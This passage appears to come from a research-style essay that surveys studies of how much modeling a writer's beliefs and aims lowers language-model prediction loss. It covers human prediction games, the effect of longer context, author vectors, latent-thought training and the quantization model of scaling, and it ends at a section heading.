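People rely much less on word-sequence counts than language models do. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used a dataset in which at least 100 people had completed each of 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The ranking of people's answers had a correlation of 0.18 with 5-gram scores. Pythia models' predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with those scores at 70 million parameters and 0.44 at 2.8 billion. As the models grew, their predictions became less like the n-gram scores and more like the human answers, but even the best model typically gave a probability of around 0.25 to words that three-quarters of people had chosen.

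If predicting text depends mostly on understanding what the writer means, people should have an advantage over language models. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a game. Sixty players, either staff and advisors of the AI safety lab Redwood Research or members of a Facebook group, went through random passages of web text, guessing each token before seeing it. The researchers paid them $30 an hour and collected 18,530 guesses.

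The players were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was right 56 percent of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player.

Accuracy differs from loss, so a second game tried to estimate human perplexity. People can't give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants instead saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one from a small GPT-2 model. They then chose one of 11 probabilities between 1 and 99 percent that the first candidate was real. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated that people's perplexity was higher than GPT-2's. This result is weaker than the first because it rests on only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people who understand a text well may still be bad at judging whether something is 90 or 99 percent likely.

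Tokens also handicap people. When the researchers kept only whole-word tokens, about 62 percent of the total, the accuracy gap narrowed considerably. Roger later said that peer review had shown the original results to be slightly overstated, but he remained confident that people do much worse than the smallest base models in practical use.

People are surely much better than a model with 125 million parameters at working out what a writer believes and wants, yet the model beat them in this comparison. So whatever people gained from understanding the writer was worth less than what the model gained from everything else. The comparison doesn't measure either gain. Understanding the writer might reduce people's loss a good deal, while not knowing how often each word occurs might increase it even more.

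### Would practice have changed the result?

The most common objection in comments on the researchers' earlier blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, was that the players were beginners. When we call a Go program superhuman, we are comparing it with professionals who have spent years on the game. Seven players each made more than 500 guesses over roughly five hours, and their accuracy was between 26 and 32 percent, no better than the average, so a few hours of practice don't help much. But five hours is very little next to a model's training, and nobody measured the effect of months of practice.

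Some older evidence suggests that skilled people can do better. Around 1950, Claude Shannon used human guesses to estimate the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, or a perplexity of about 7 to 60 per token. The low end would be better than the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, whose perplexity is about 12 on a different mix of text. But Shannon had only two subjects and one book, and he was trying to put bounds on an ideal predictor. A later measurement on the same book gave a higher figure.

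Even if years of practice would let people win at next-token prediction, I think this would do little to support the idea that the loss mainly rewards understanding minds. Adults already know how to read other people, so the practice would teach them other things, such as where the tokenizer splits a word, how often writers choose "earned" over "deserved", and how to turn a hunch into a calibrated probability.

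A harder objection to answer is that players may not have been able to use their understanding in the game. One commenter argued that the brain's language areas may predict words very well without giving us conscious access to the result, so a player has to reconstruct those predictions by slow reasoning. If that is right, the game measured how well people can report their predictions, and it is weaker evidence of how much understanding a writer helps with prediction. No one has a good way to test this from behavior alone.

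The players' mistakes suggest that access wasn't the whole problem. One player reported guessing "deserved" where the text had "earned", "drive" where it had "dedication", and "sincere" where it had "congratulations". The player had understood the writer's point each time but got no credit for it. Another commenter proposed that perplexity puts a lot of weight on choices like these, between equally suitable words, and little on the gist or the writer's mood, which matter more in ordinary life.

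Language model probabilities are better than probabilities estimated from people's guesses of the next word at predicting how much effort a word takes to process. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) found evidence for three reasons: samples of human guesses are too small to give fine-grained probabilities, and the models are better at distinguishing words with similar meanings and at assigning accurate probabilities to rare words. The last two abilities also lower pretraining loss, and neither requires much insight into the writer.

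The player with the near misses also found that guessing got easier further into an essay, once it was clearer who the author was and why they were writing. We would expect this if modeling the writer helps, but the player was right only about 20 percent of the time, and the researchers didn't report how accuracy changed with position in the text.

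## What does a longer context add?

Researchers can measure how much a longer context helps a language model by giving it more or less of the same document and comparing its losses. What the model learns about the writer from the distant text can't lower the loss by more than that text does as a whole, so the difference in loss is an upper limit on the gain from that learning. The limit doesn't cover what the model has already inferred about the writer from the last few words.

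### How far back the gain goes

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters changed through long documents. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the loss per character was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters (2,000 tokens), with no sign of leveling off. Three of the models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters. The researchers trained the fourth themselves on at least a hundred times less data, and its loss followed a similar curve but was somewhat higher.

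The loss on English Wikipedia declined in the same way, but the loss on poetry was much higher and seemed to reach a plateau. Poetry is much more personal than encyclopedia writing, so if distant text helped mainly by revealing one writer's mind, we would expect the opposite pattern. This is weak evidence, because the difference may instead reflect how much of each genre was in the training data.

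Models learn to use distant text slowly. In the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, the loss at short distances quickly came close to its final value, while the loss at long distances improved much more gradually. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports something similar for the largest Pythia model. Its loss was the same at every position in a text early in training, and only later became lower further into the text. With too little training data, a longer context can increase the loss on new text. In the experiments of *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, this happened to small models once the context passed a certain length, and that length grew with the amount of training data.

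Scheibner and colleagues compared losses at different positions, where the tokens to predict also differ. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, had models predict the same 32 tokens while varying how much earlier text the models saw. They used 500 old books, 500 scientific documents and four models with up to 70 billion parameters. The loss fell smoothly over twelve doublings of the context. They estimated from their fits that each doubling reduced the loss by roughly 80 percent as much as the one before.

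As the context grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, the models' uncertainty about the next token fell by 1.3 to 1.5 bits, or about 1 nat, and their loss tracked it closely. So in these documents, inferences from text before the last 16 tokens could lower the loss by at most about 1 nat per token. If the fitted curve holds over the whole range, about three-quarters of the drop in uncertainty comes from the nearest 2,500 bytes.

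Beyond a few thousand tokens, the gain is small and spread over many tokens. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran three models on six Project Gutenberg books and found that extending the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the loss by about 0.1 nats per token. When the context grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 53 to 55 percent of tokens became easier to predict and about 45 percent became harder. Because these effects partly cancel, the net gain is only a rough limit on how much any one kind of inference lowers the loss.

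### The in-context learning score

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined the in-context learning score as the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th, so it is negative when context helps. The drop in loss between those two positions was under 0.15 nats early in training. It grew abruptly while the models were training on roughly their third to fifth billion tokens, then stayed near 0.4 nats.

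During the same period, the models developed induction heads, components that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. The researchers compared predictions for the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the change. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley" until then. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) found the same overlap in timing in Pythia models, between 1 and 2 billion tokens of training.

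The drop of 0.4 nats was almost the same for a model with two layers as for one with 13 billion parameters, and comparing other positions gave a similar result. Larger models had lower loss throughout, but most of their advantage over small models appeared within the first ten tokens. Lufkin and colleagues later found much the same pattern when comparing models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model's loss curve was lower but had nearly the same shape.

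The score does not show that a large model learns no more about a writer from a page of text than a tiny one does. It is a difference between two losses, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) notes that a change in either one can change the score. The larger model starts from a lower loss at the 50th token, so a further drop of 0.4 nats may require harder inferences, as Olsson and colleagues point out. A large model might also recognize a type of writer within the first ten tokens, and the score would not capture that.

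### Shuffling and deleting the distant text

Researchers have tested which features of distant text matter by damaging it in various ways and measuring how much of its benefit remains. In the classic experiment, from *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) trained models with GPT-2's architecture on 103 million words of Wikipedia, giving some of them 512 extra tokens of earlier text. If, for example, the intact extra text lowered the loss by 0.04 nats and a shuffled version lowered it by only 0.01, shuffling would have removed 75 percent of the usable information.

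A model trained only on ordinary text may do badly on shuffled text just because such text is unfamiliar, so O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model for each kind of damage. The mid-range figures below are for the first 256 tokens after the damaged text, and the long-range figures are for the next 256.

| Change to the 512 distant tokens | Information lost, mid-range | Information lost, long-range |
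|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the document | 55% | 69% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle words within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only nouns | 20% | None |

Shuffling the sentences removed little information, although it destroys the order in which a writer develops an argument. Shuffling words within three-word groups can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet it removed only 14 percent of the mid-range information. Most of the mid-range benefit therefore didn't depend on the exact claims in the distant text, which a model would need in order to infer the writer's beliefs.

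These percentages are all shares of a small total. Going from 256 to 768 tokens of context lowered perplexity by about 4 percent, or 0.04 nats per token. The models were also small, and a larger one might gain more from word order and sentence order.

Newer studies use larger models, but they damage the text only at test time. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, compared intact and scrambled context in ten corpora from six language families, mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Intact order still helped at distances approaching 1,000 tokens, and its benefit per token was roughly inversely proportional to distance. Measured in nats, the benefit fell a little faster, so each tenfold range of distance contributed about two-thirds as much as the previous, nearer one. Distant text helped very little when it was scrambled.

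The last result probably understates what the words alone can provide, because the models had not trained on scrambled text. O'Connor and Andreas found that deleting words only at test time raised the loss considerably, even where models trained on the thinned text lost no useful information. Lufkin and colleagues shuffled long chunks of the context but left the nearest chunk in place. This milder change also made the context less useful, though less so when the chunks were longer. Neither study repeats the 2021 experiment at a larger scale, since that would require training large models on damaged text.

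### Names, topics or minds

Distant text could lower the loss by supplying names and phrases that come up again, by revealing the topic and style, or by revealing what the writer believes and wants. The evidence for repetition is the most direct. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the gain from context disappeared. Their evidence for large models is only correlational.

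Hu and colleagues found that nouns and adjectives gained most from distant text, and that the first token of a word generally gained more than later ones. A token also tended to gain more when the five-token sequence ending in it was more common in the added text than in the original context. The rank correlations were between 0.31 and 0.53, so much of the variation could have other causes.

Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grows, the models predict more of the tokens with near certainty. This accounts for about half of the fall in average uncertainty, and the rest comes from a slow shift across the other tokens. Copying a repeated name would produce near certainty, while knowing a writer's opinions rarely settles the exact next word. Repetition and opinion can overlap, though, as with the letter-writer who keeps saying "scheme".

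O'Connor and Andreas replaced context with older text, and the result puts a rough limit on the other two explanations. A writer's style and lasting beliefs should show about as clearly in the older text as in the text it replaced, but the older text kept only 45 percent of the mid-range benefit and 31 percent of the long-range benefit. If we apply these shares to the 0.04-nat total, the writer's lasting traits saved at most 0.01 to 0.02 nats per token, and topic and recurring names must account for some of that. The limit applies only to small models on Wikipedia, where most articles have several writers, and it leaves out a writer's immediate intentions, which can change from one paragraph to the next.

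We can't tell from the loss curves alone which explanation is right. Scheibner and colleagues describe how a hidden variable shared by the whole text could produce them. For example, each document might draw its words from one of many bags with different word frequencies. A model that has read more of the document can better infer which bag the words come from, so its loss falls with longer context even if no word directly influences another. The loss should eventually level off at the entropy of a single bag. Since it hadn't leveled off on web pages, they conclude that this entropy would have to be less than half a bit per character. A predictor that uses only token frequencies had a loss of 2.90 bits in the *LEACE* experiment, and knowing the topic would hardly bring it down to half a bit. The shared variable would therefore have to be far more specific than a topic, or be combined with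 local word order.

In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) accounts for the same curves with a hidden grammar. Each document has some grammar rules switched on and others off, and the first use of a rule reveals its setting, which saves ln 2 (0.69) nats. New rules appear less often as the document goes on, so the saving per token shrinks. De Giuli read the data points off Scheibner and colleagues' graphs, and the resulting formula fits most of the curves very well. The fit is worst at the longest contexts for Llama and Qwen, whose losses kept falling where the formula flattens out.

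De Giuli's grammars are random, with no topics, beliefs or goals, so a model needn't infer any of these for its loss to fall in this way. But the formula's good fit doesn't show that grammar is the explanation. De Giuli found that it fits equally well if each rule reveals only a twentieth as much and the grammar has about 10,000 hidden symbols (categories such as "noun phrase") instead of several dozen. The formula would also be the same if it described opinions instead of rules.

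The two accounts also imply different floors for the loss. De Giuli's fit for one of the models on web text levels off at 0.72 bits per character, against less than 0.5 for Scheibner and colleagues' single bag. The gap is more than 0.7 nats per token, about seven times what Hu and colleagues' models gained from extending the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Estimates of how much inferring a hidden variable could still reduce the loss therefore depend heavily on assumptions about what happens beyond the measured range.

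The curve of loss against token position can't show how much of the benefit of longer context comes from modeling the writer's mind. Suppose a diarist's dog is equally likely to be called Rex or Bruno, the diarist is equally likely to use "shall" or "will" throughout, and they are equally likely to trust their brother and always call him "kind" or distrust him and always call him "sly". If one of these words appears at token 50 and the same choice comes up at token 500, the earlier word reduces the loss on the later one by 0.69 nats. The loss at each position would be the same whether the model had copied a name, picked up a habit of style or inferred an opinion.

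The curves might still separate the explanations if each worked at its own distance, because the gain would then change abruptly at certain context lengths. Lufkin and colleagues found no such change in books or scientific documents. They found differently shaped curves for computer code and for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. In code, the gain from each doubling of context stayed flat up to about 1,000 bytes, and in Lean it peaked at a few hundred bytes. Lean proofs reveal very little about what their writers believe or want, especially since the researchers had removed all comments, but earlier text still made them easier to predict.

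To isolate how much knowing about the writer lowers the loss, an experiment has to change what the model knows about the writer without changing the document's names or topic. For example, it could add the writer's other texts to the context.

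## How much does the loss fall when a model is given more about the writer?

The information share is how far the loss falls when the predictor knows more about the writer. The experiments that come closest to measuring it give language models extra information. Some add the author's identity or other texts by the same person, and others add a reconstruction of the reasoning behind the text. All of this information covers more than the writer's mind, so only part of the gain can be credited to knowing about the mind, and in some cases only a small part.

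### The author's identity

Delasalles, Lamprier and Denoyer (2019), in *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models*, trained recurrent neural networks, the usual design before transformers, on two datasets, one of 45,000 titles of machine learning papers by 1,000 authors and the other of 40,000 New York Times headlines from articles by 500 journalists. One network learned a vector (a list of numbers) for each author and received the author's vector before the first word of each text. An otherwise similar network had no information about authors.

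| Test texts | Perplexity without author | Perplexity with author | Fall in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles, same years as training | 53.8 | 48.0 | 0.11 |
| Paper titles, later years | 80.7 | 77.2 | 0.04 |
| Headlines, same years as training | 112.4 | 100.1 | 0.12 |
| Headlines, later years | 114.5 | 113.1 | 0.01 |

Both networks had the same words as input, so the gain comes from the author vector. The gain approximates the mutual information between the next token and the author's identity, given the words so far. It includes the effect of every lasting trait that a network could learn from a few dozen texts per author, so the authors' opinions can account for only part of the 0.11 or 0.12 nats.

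Most of the gain probably came from information about subject matter. When the researchers plotted the vectors of the machine learning authors, those who worked on computer vision and those who worked on language formed separate clusters. At the newspaper, the journalists whose vectors changed most over the years had moved between sections, for example from movies to dining.

The results for later years support the same conclusion. People usually change topics faster than they change their convictions or style, so a vector that mainly captured convictions should have kept most of its benefit on later texts. Letting each author's vector change from year to year helped somewhat, but the total gain on these texts was only 0.08 nats for titles and 0.03 for headlines. Headlines are also a poor test of what journalists think, because editors usually write them.

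The titles are only about 18 tokens long and the headlines about 12, so a model has little chance to work out who is writing. In a long document, the opening paragraphs would contain much of the information the vector supplied, so knowing the author would lower the loss per token by less.

### A person's earlier messages

An author vector works only for authors in the training data. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, instead gave a model people's earlier messages, so it could also use the writing of people who weren't in the training data. They combined Facebook posts and tweets from just over 100,000 people, each with at least 50 posts and 1,000 words.

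Their model, HaRT (human-aware recurrent transformer), is a modified version of the small GPT-2. It processes one person's messages in chronological order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block it updates a vector called the user state:

U(new) = tanh(W₁ × U(old) + W₂ × H)

Here H is the output of a late layer for the current block, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The tanh function keeps every number in the state between −1 and 1. In the next block, an early layer uses the state to help determine which earlier words each word attends to. The state therefore gives the model a compressed record of what the person wrote before the current block.

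The researchers tested HaRT on 2,000 people whose messages were not in the training data. The original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 116.35 on these messages. A GPT-2 further trained on the same social media data as HaRT reached 48.51, and HaRT reached 26.11. The drop from 48.51 to 26.11 is 0.62 nats per token, about five times the gain from author vectors in the 2019 experiment. The paper's appendix lists 27.5 for HaRT on what it describes as the same test set, which would make the drop 0.57 nats.

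We can't attribute all of this improvement to people's beliefs and goals, because the comparison changed several things at once. GPT-2 trained on single messages with no earlier text. Tweets in the group's later corpus average about 27 tokens, so GPT-2 would typically have had a dozen or so tokens of context for predicting a word in a tweet. HaRT could attend to as many as 1,023 earlier tokens in the same block, in addition to the user state.

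Longer context lowers the loss even without a user state. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, the loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The comparison is loose because separate messages are less related than the parts of one document, but it suggests that much of HaRT's advantage could come from longer context.

The earlier messages also contain a lot of information that isn't about anyone's mind. If someone posts every Saturday about the same football club, mentions a daughter called Mia and types "gonna" for "going to", a model could predict these details in later messages by copying them, without inferring anything about the person's opinions.

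A better baseline would be the same model given an equal amount of text by someone else who posts about the same subjects. The gain over this baseline would still include style, but much less of it would come from topic. The paper doesn't report this comparison, or HaRT's perplexity without the user state. Training HaRT on four blocks per person instead of two lowered perplexity a good deal, and eight blocks lowered it further. But more blocks also meant more training text, so some of the improvement may not come from having more text from each person as context.

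For short messages by frequent posters, the total saving of 0.62 nats is a rough ceiling on the information share of traits inferred from the earlier messages, as with distant text in a single document. The ceiling is rough because neither model is ideal. It doesn't limit the value of what the current message reveals about its writer, or of traits that none of the person's messages reveal.

Learning how people in general write on social media lowered GPT-2's loss even more. Further training on the social media messages, with no information about individuals, had already reduced it by 0.87 nats.

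HaRT did learn something about its writers. After further training on each task, its estimates of people's ages correlated at 0.87 with their real ages, compared with 0.84 for GPT-2. For openness, a personality trait, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.52. Openness is closer to a mental trait than age, which a model might infer from mentions of exams or grandchildren.

The researchers also tested whether the models could tell if a tweet was for or against something, such as atheism or legal abortion. HaRT scored 71.1 on a 100-point scale and GPT-2 scored 68.6. However, HaRT scored 70.8 with only the tweet, so nearly all of its advantage came from pretraining rather than from the writer's earlier tweets. Many people in this dataset had few earlier tweets, which limits how much history could have helped.

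### The same idea in a larger model

A larger model might not need a person's history, because it has already learned from text by a vast number of people. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. (The ecological fallacy in the title is the mistake of treating several texts by one person as if they were independent.)

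They dropped the separate user state and joined each author's documents in chronological order, up to 8,192 tokens. They continued pretraining on about 890 million tokens by 118,000 authors, from Reddit, Twitter, blogs, books, Stack Exchange and Amazon reviews. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on the same corpus one document at a time.

The evaluation used eight tasks. Two were to guess a blogger's age and occupation, four were to predict a review's star rating (one task for each of four product categories), and two were to predict a tweet's sentiment and its stance on a topic. In one set of tests, the researchers froze each model and trained only a simple classifier on its internal activations. The scores below are out of 100.

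| Task | Original Llama, document only | Original Llama, with history | Trained on separate documents, document only | Trained on authors' histories, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie rating | 58.0 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 |
| Business rating | 66.0 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 66.8 |
| Stance | 64.3 | 63.0 | 69.3 | 67.1 |
| Occupation | 47.5 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 54.7 |

Adding an author's history lowered the original Llama's scores on the ratings, stance and sentiment, and raised them only for age and occupation. Continued pretraining on authors' histories made the history more useful. On stance, though, the control model scored higher with the tweet alone than the history-trained model did when also given the author's earlier tweets. Of the tasks in the table, stance is closest to a writer's beliefs, but the median author in that dataset had only one document, so there was often no history to use.

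History helped the original Llama more when the researchers adjusted the models themselves for each task, as well as the classifier. It raised the scores on all four kinds of review, for example from 70.9 to 74.4 for businesses, but did not help on stance or sentiment.

A writer's history can help a model or mislead it. In one case, the model had to decide whether the writer of a tweet was for or against atheism. The tweet condemned a politician for leaving family planning out of foreign aid. Without history the model answered "against", but when given the same writer's earlier tweets, which objected to religious groups in schools, it correctly answered "for". In the other case, someone wrote a delighted restaurant review and gave four stars, but the model that had seen the person's earlier reviews, which were mostly angry, predicted one star.

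The study's main results are all task scores, not next-token losses, so we can't tell from them whether the 0.62 nats would shrink in a larger model. A stance score can't be converted into nats because each tweet counts once towards it, regardless of how many tokens the tweet has or how many of them depend on the writer's stance.

The researchers could update only about 0.17 percent of the model's parameters, so the study may also understate what full pretraining on authors' histories would achieve.

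### The reasoning behind a text

Another way to give a model more information about the writer is to write out the thinking that might have led to the text. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that published writing is the compressed result of much longer thinking, most of which never reaches the page. It tests whether a model learns more from the same text when some of that thinking is added back.

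They split each document into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the preceding text and the passage itself, and asked it for the missing background knowledge and reasoning. They then trained a model on the original text together with these synthetic thoughts. Half of the thoughts came before their passages, to teach the model to use thoughts, and half came after, to teach it to infer them.

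Each method trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 8 billion tokens. The source text was 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, so the methods repeated the pages many times or added other text. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
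| The same pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| New pages throughout | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning written in | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

When the researchers trained on the same thoughts as separate texts, detached from the passages they explained, the scores fell to 22.4 and 20.2. Pairing each thought with its passage therefore accounted for about half of the GSM8K gain over repeating the same pages, and about 15 percent of the MATH gain.

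These scores don't measure how far the loss would fall if a predictor knew what the writer was thinking, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each thought after seeing the passage, so a thought could reveal the words that follow. Suppose the letter-writer from earlier is equally likely to be angry or pleased, an angry writer always calls the verdict a "disgrace", and a pleased one always calls it a "triumph". The loss on that word is 0.69 nats. If the thought "the writer is angry" comes first, the loss on the word drops to zero. But the model had only a 50 percent chance of predicting that thought, so the thought itself has a loss of 0.69 nats and the total is the same.

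A fair accounting has to charge for the thought as well. In a further experiment, where TinyLlama wrote its own thoughts, Ruan and colleagues used a measure that does this:

ln p(X) ≥ average of [ln p(Z, X) − ln q(Z | X)]

X is the passage, Z is a thought, and q is the probability that the model infers that thought from the passage. The average is over thoughts drawn from q. In the letter example, p(Z, X) is 1/2 and q is 1, so the right side is −0.69, the same as without the thought. Over four rounds in which the model wrote thoughts and then trained on them, this measure kept improving on new documents, so the model was learning to use and produce better thoughts. But the measure doesn't isolate how much any one kind of thought reduces the loss.

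The content of the thoughts also limits what we can learn about minds from the experiment. One page explained a statistical method and told readers to center their data first, and GPT-4o-mini supplied a paragraph on why uncentered data gives misleading results, which any competent author would need to know. On mathematical pages, the missing reasoning is mostly about the subject, and very little of it is about what the particular author believes or wants from the reader. A political column might depend much more on its author's aims, but the researchers trained only on mathematics.

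### Thoughts that the model writes from the context

A model can also write thoughts before it sees what comes next. In an early version of this, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) had Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, generate a short thought after every token of a text. A small added network set the relative weight of the predictions made with and without the thought. Training reinforced thoughts that made the next few real tokens more probable than the model's other thoughts at the same point did.

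In theory such thoughts have an information share of zero, because the model produces them from the context alone. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, an optimal language model would gain nothing from them. Any reduction in loss therefore comes from the model's own excess loss, because thinking gives it more computing steps to work out what the context already implies. The method therefore tests what a model fails to infer without this extra thinking, which may or may not concern the writer.

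Zelikman and colleagues found little improvement on average and a disproportionately large improvement on difficult tokens. They suspect that extra thought has little or no effect on most online text, since it can't do much to improve a prediction that is already almost certain, such as "-ing" after "run-". In the example they examined, the thoughts helped most where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of an applicable theorem or the first words of the next step in a proof.

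Although this training barely changed the average loss, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 5.9 to 10.9 percent, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, from 36.3 to 47.2 percent. Training on C4's general web pages instead of technical ones raised accuracy less, to 8.1 percent on GSM8K and 42.6 percent on CommonsenseQA.

The results from Zelikman and colleagues don't establish that unspoken reasoning about writers helps very little on an average token. They mention that readers must infer the theory of mind underlying a conversation (the understanding of what other people think), but their main training text was technical web pages chosen because reasoning would help there, and the useful thoughts they show are about mathematics and chemistry. The thoughts were also short, at 16 tokens in the C4 run, and the model may already make the easy inferences about writers without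 them.

Later methods changed how the model learns to think. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages, finally returning it to ordinary prediction without written thoughts. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does the same for the next segment of text.

The method that bears most directly on the loss comes from Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*. It rewards each thought by the amount it adds to the log-probability of the real next token:

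reward = ln p(next token | context, thought) − ln p(next token | context)

The second term of the reward comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the next token without generating a thought first. If the copy gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises it to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92 nats. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy from the thought.

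In the corpus of drug reviews by writers A and B, a writer who has already written "safe" once is 90 percent likely to be A. If the model concludes in its thought that the writer is A and then gives "safe" a probability of 0.9, its expected loss is 0.50 nats. If the copy ignores the earlier "safe" and gives the word a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69, so the average reward for the thought is 0.19. But if the copy already weighs the earlier "safe" correctly, its loss is 0.47 and the average reward is -0.03, because the model committed to A despite a 10 percent chance of B. Such a reward would therefore favor explicit reasoning about a writer only where the model isn't already making the inference silently, and only if the reasoning isn't more confident than the text supports.

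Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied this to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewarding one randomly chosen token per document. Its average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary further pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.8 to 61.3.

Benchmark scores don't show what the thoughts were about. But the reward gives each thought a value in nats, so researchers could sort thoughts by subject and average the rewards of those about the writer's beliefs or aims. On letters pages and forums, this would measure how much a model still gains from reasoning about writers in words. It would miss what the model had already learned to infer without writing out a thought, which in a well-trained model could be most of its inferences about writers.

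## Can the loss be divided into separate skills?

The writer's share of the loss is hard to define partly because the credit each cue gets for a prediction depends on the order in which we add the cues. This problem would disappear if a language model's ability consisted of many separate skills, each lowering the loss on its own set of tokens. We could then add up the reductions from the skills that involve writers and divide by the total reduction.

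*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or a basic skill. The theory is meant to explain why the loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly.

### The Quantization Model

The theory rests on three hypotheses. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained model learns them in order of usefulness, and a larger model simply gets further down the list. Finally, the share of tokens that need a quantum falls as a power of its place in the list. For quantum number k, that share is

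p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1.

In the simplest version, every token needs exactly one quantum. The average loss on the tokens that need it is b before the model learns the quantum and a afterwards, with the same a and b for all quanta. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of

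loss(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum is still missing. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

loss(n) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

So the part of the loss above *a* falls as a power of *n*. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size, and this part of the loss falls as the same power of model size. If instead a model learns a quantum only after it has appeared a fixed number of times in the training data, this part of the loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −α/(α+1).

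Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the first six models in the Pythia series; the seventh did not fit the curve. An exponent this small implies an extremely long list of skills, or quanta. Doubling the number of quanta would remove only about 6 percent of the remaining excess loss. The thousand most common quanta would cover 46 percent of tokens, and the million most common would cover 70 percent. The thousandth would be useful on only about one token in 22,000.

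If the theory were right in this simple form, each skill would have a definite share of the loss. Suppose one quantum is the knowledge that opponents of the plan call it a "scheme", that it is needed to predict one token in 10,000, and that it lowers the loss on those tokens from 0.69 nats to zero. It would then save an average of 0.00007 nats per token, whatever else the model had learned. The share due to modeling writers would be the sum of all such savings divided by the total savings, but someone would have to find the relevant quanta in a list of mostly very rare ones.

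Michaud and colleagues show that several other assumptions about a and b also produce power laws or something close to them, for example that rarer quanta start from a higher loss. So a good power-law fit to the overall loss curve doesn't show how many nats any one skill saves.

### Sudden learning under a smooth average

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with known skills. Each input was a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits was a 1, and its position determined which of 500 subtasks the network had to perform. The other 100 bits were random. In each subtask, the network had to say whether the number of 1s at three particular positions among these 100 bits was odd or even, and it had to learn the positions from examples. The frequency of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4.

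The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply, usually earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, following a power law, as the networks got larger or trained for longer. In theory, the exponent for training time should have been 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected from their rarity.

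The task's design also makes sudden learning likely, because a network that has found two of the three positions can still do no better than guessing. The same is true of the yes-or-no answer that depends both on the truth and on whether the writer is lying. But much of what helps to predict text is useful even when a model knows only part of it. For example, a model that knows a few of the words that opponents of a plan favor can guess a writer's side somewhat better than chance. The experiment shows that a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes, but it doesn't show that the smooth curves of language models do.

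### Tokens that need several skills

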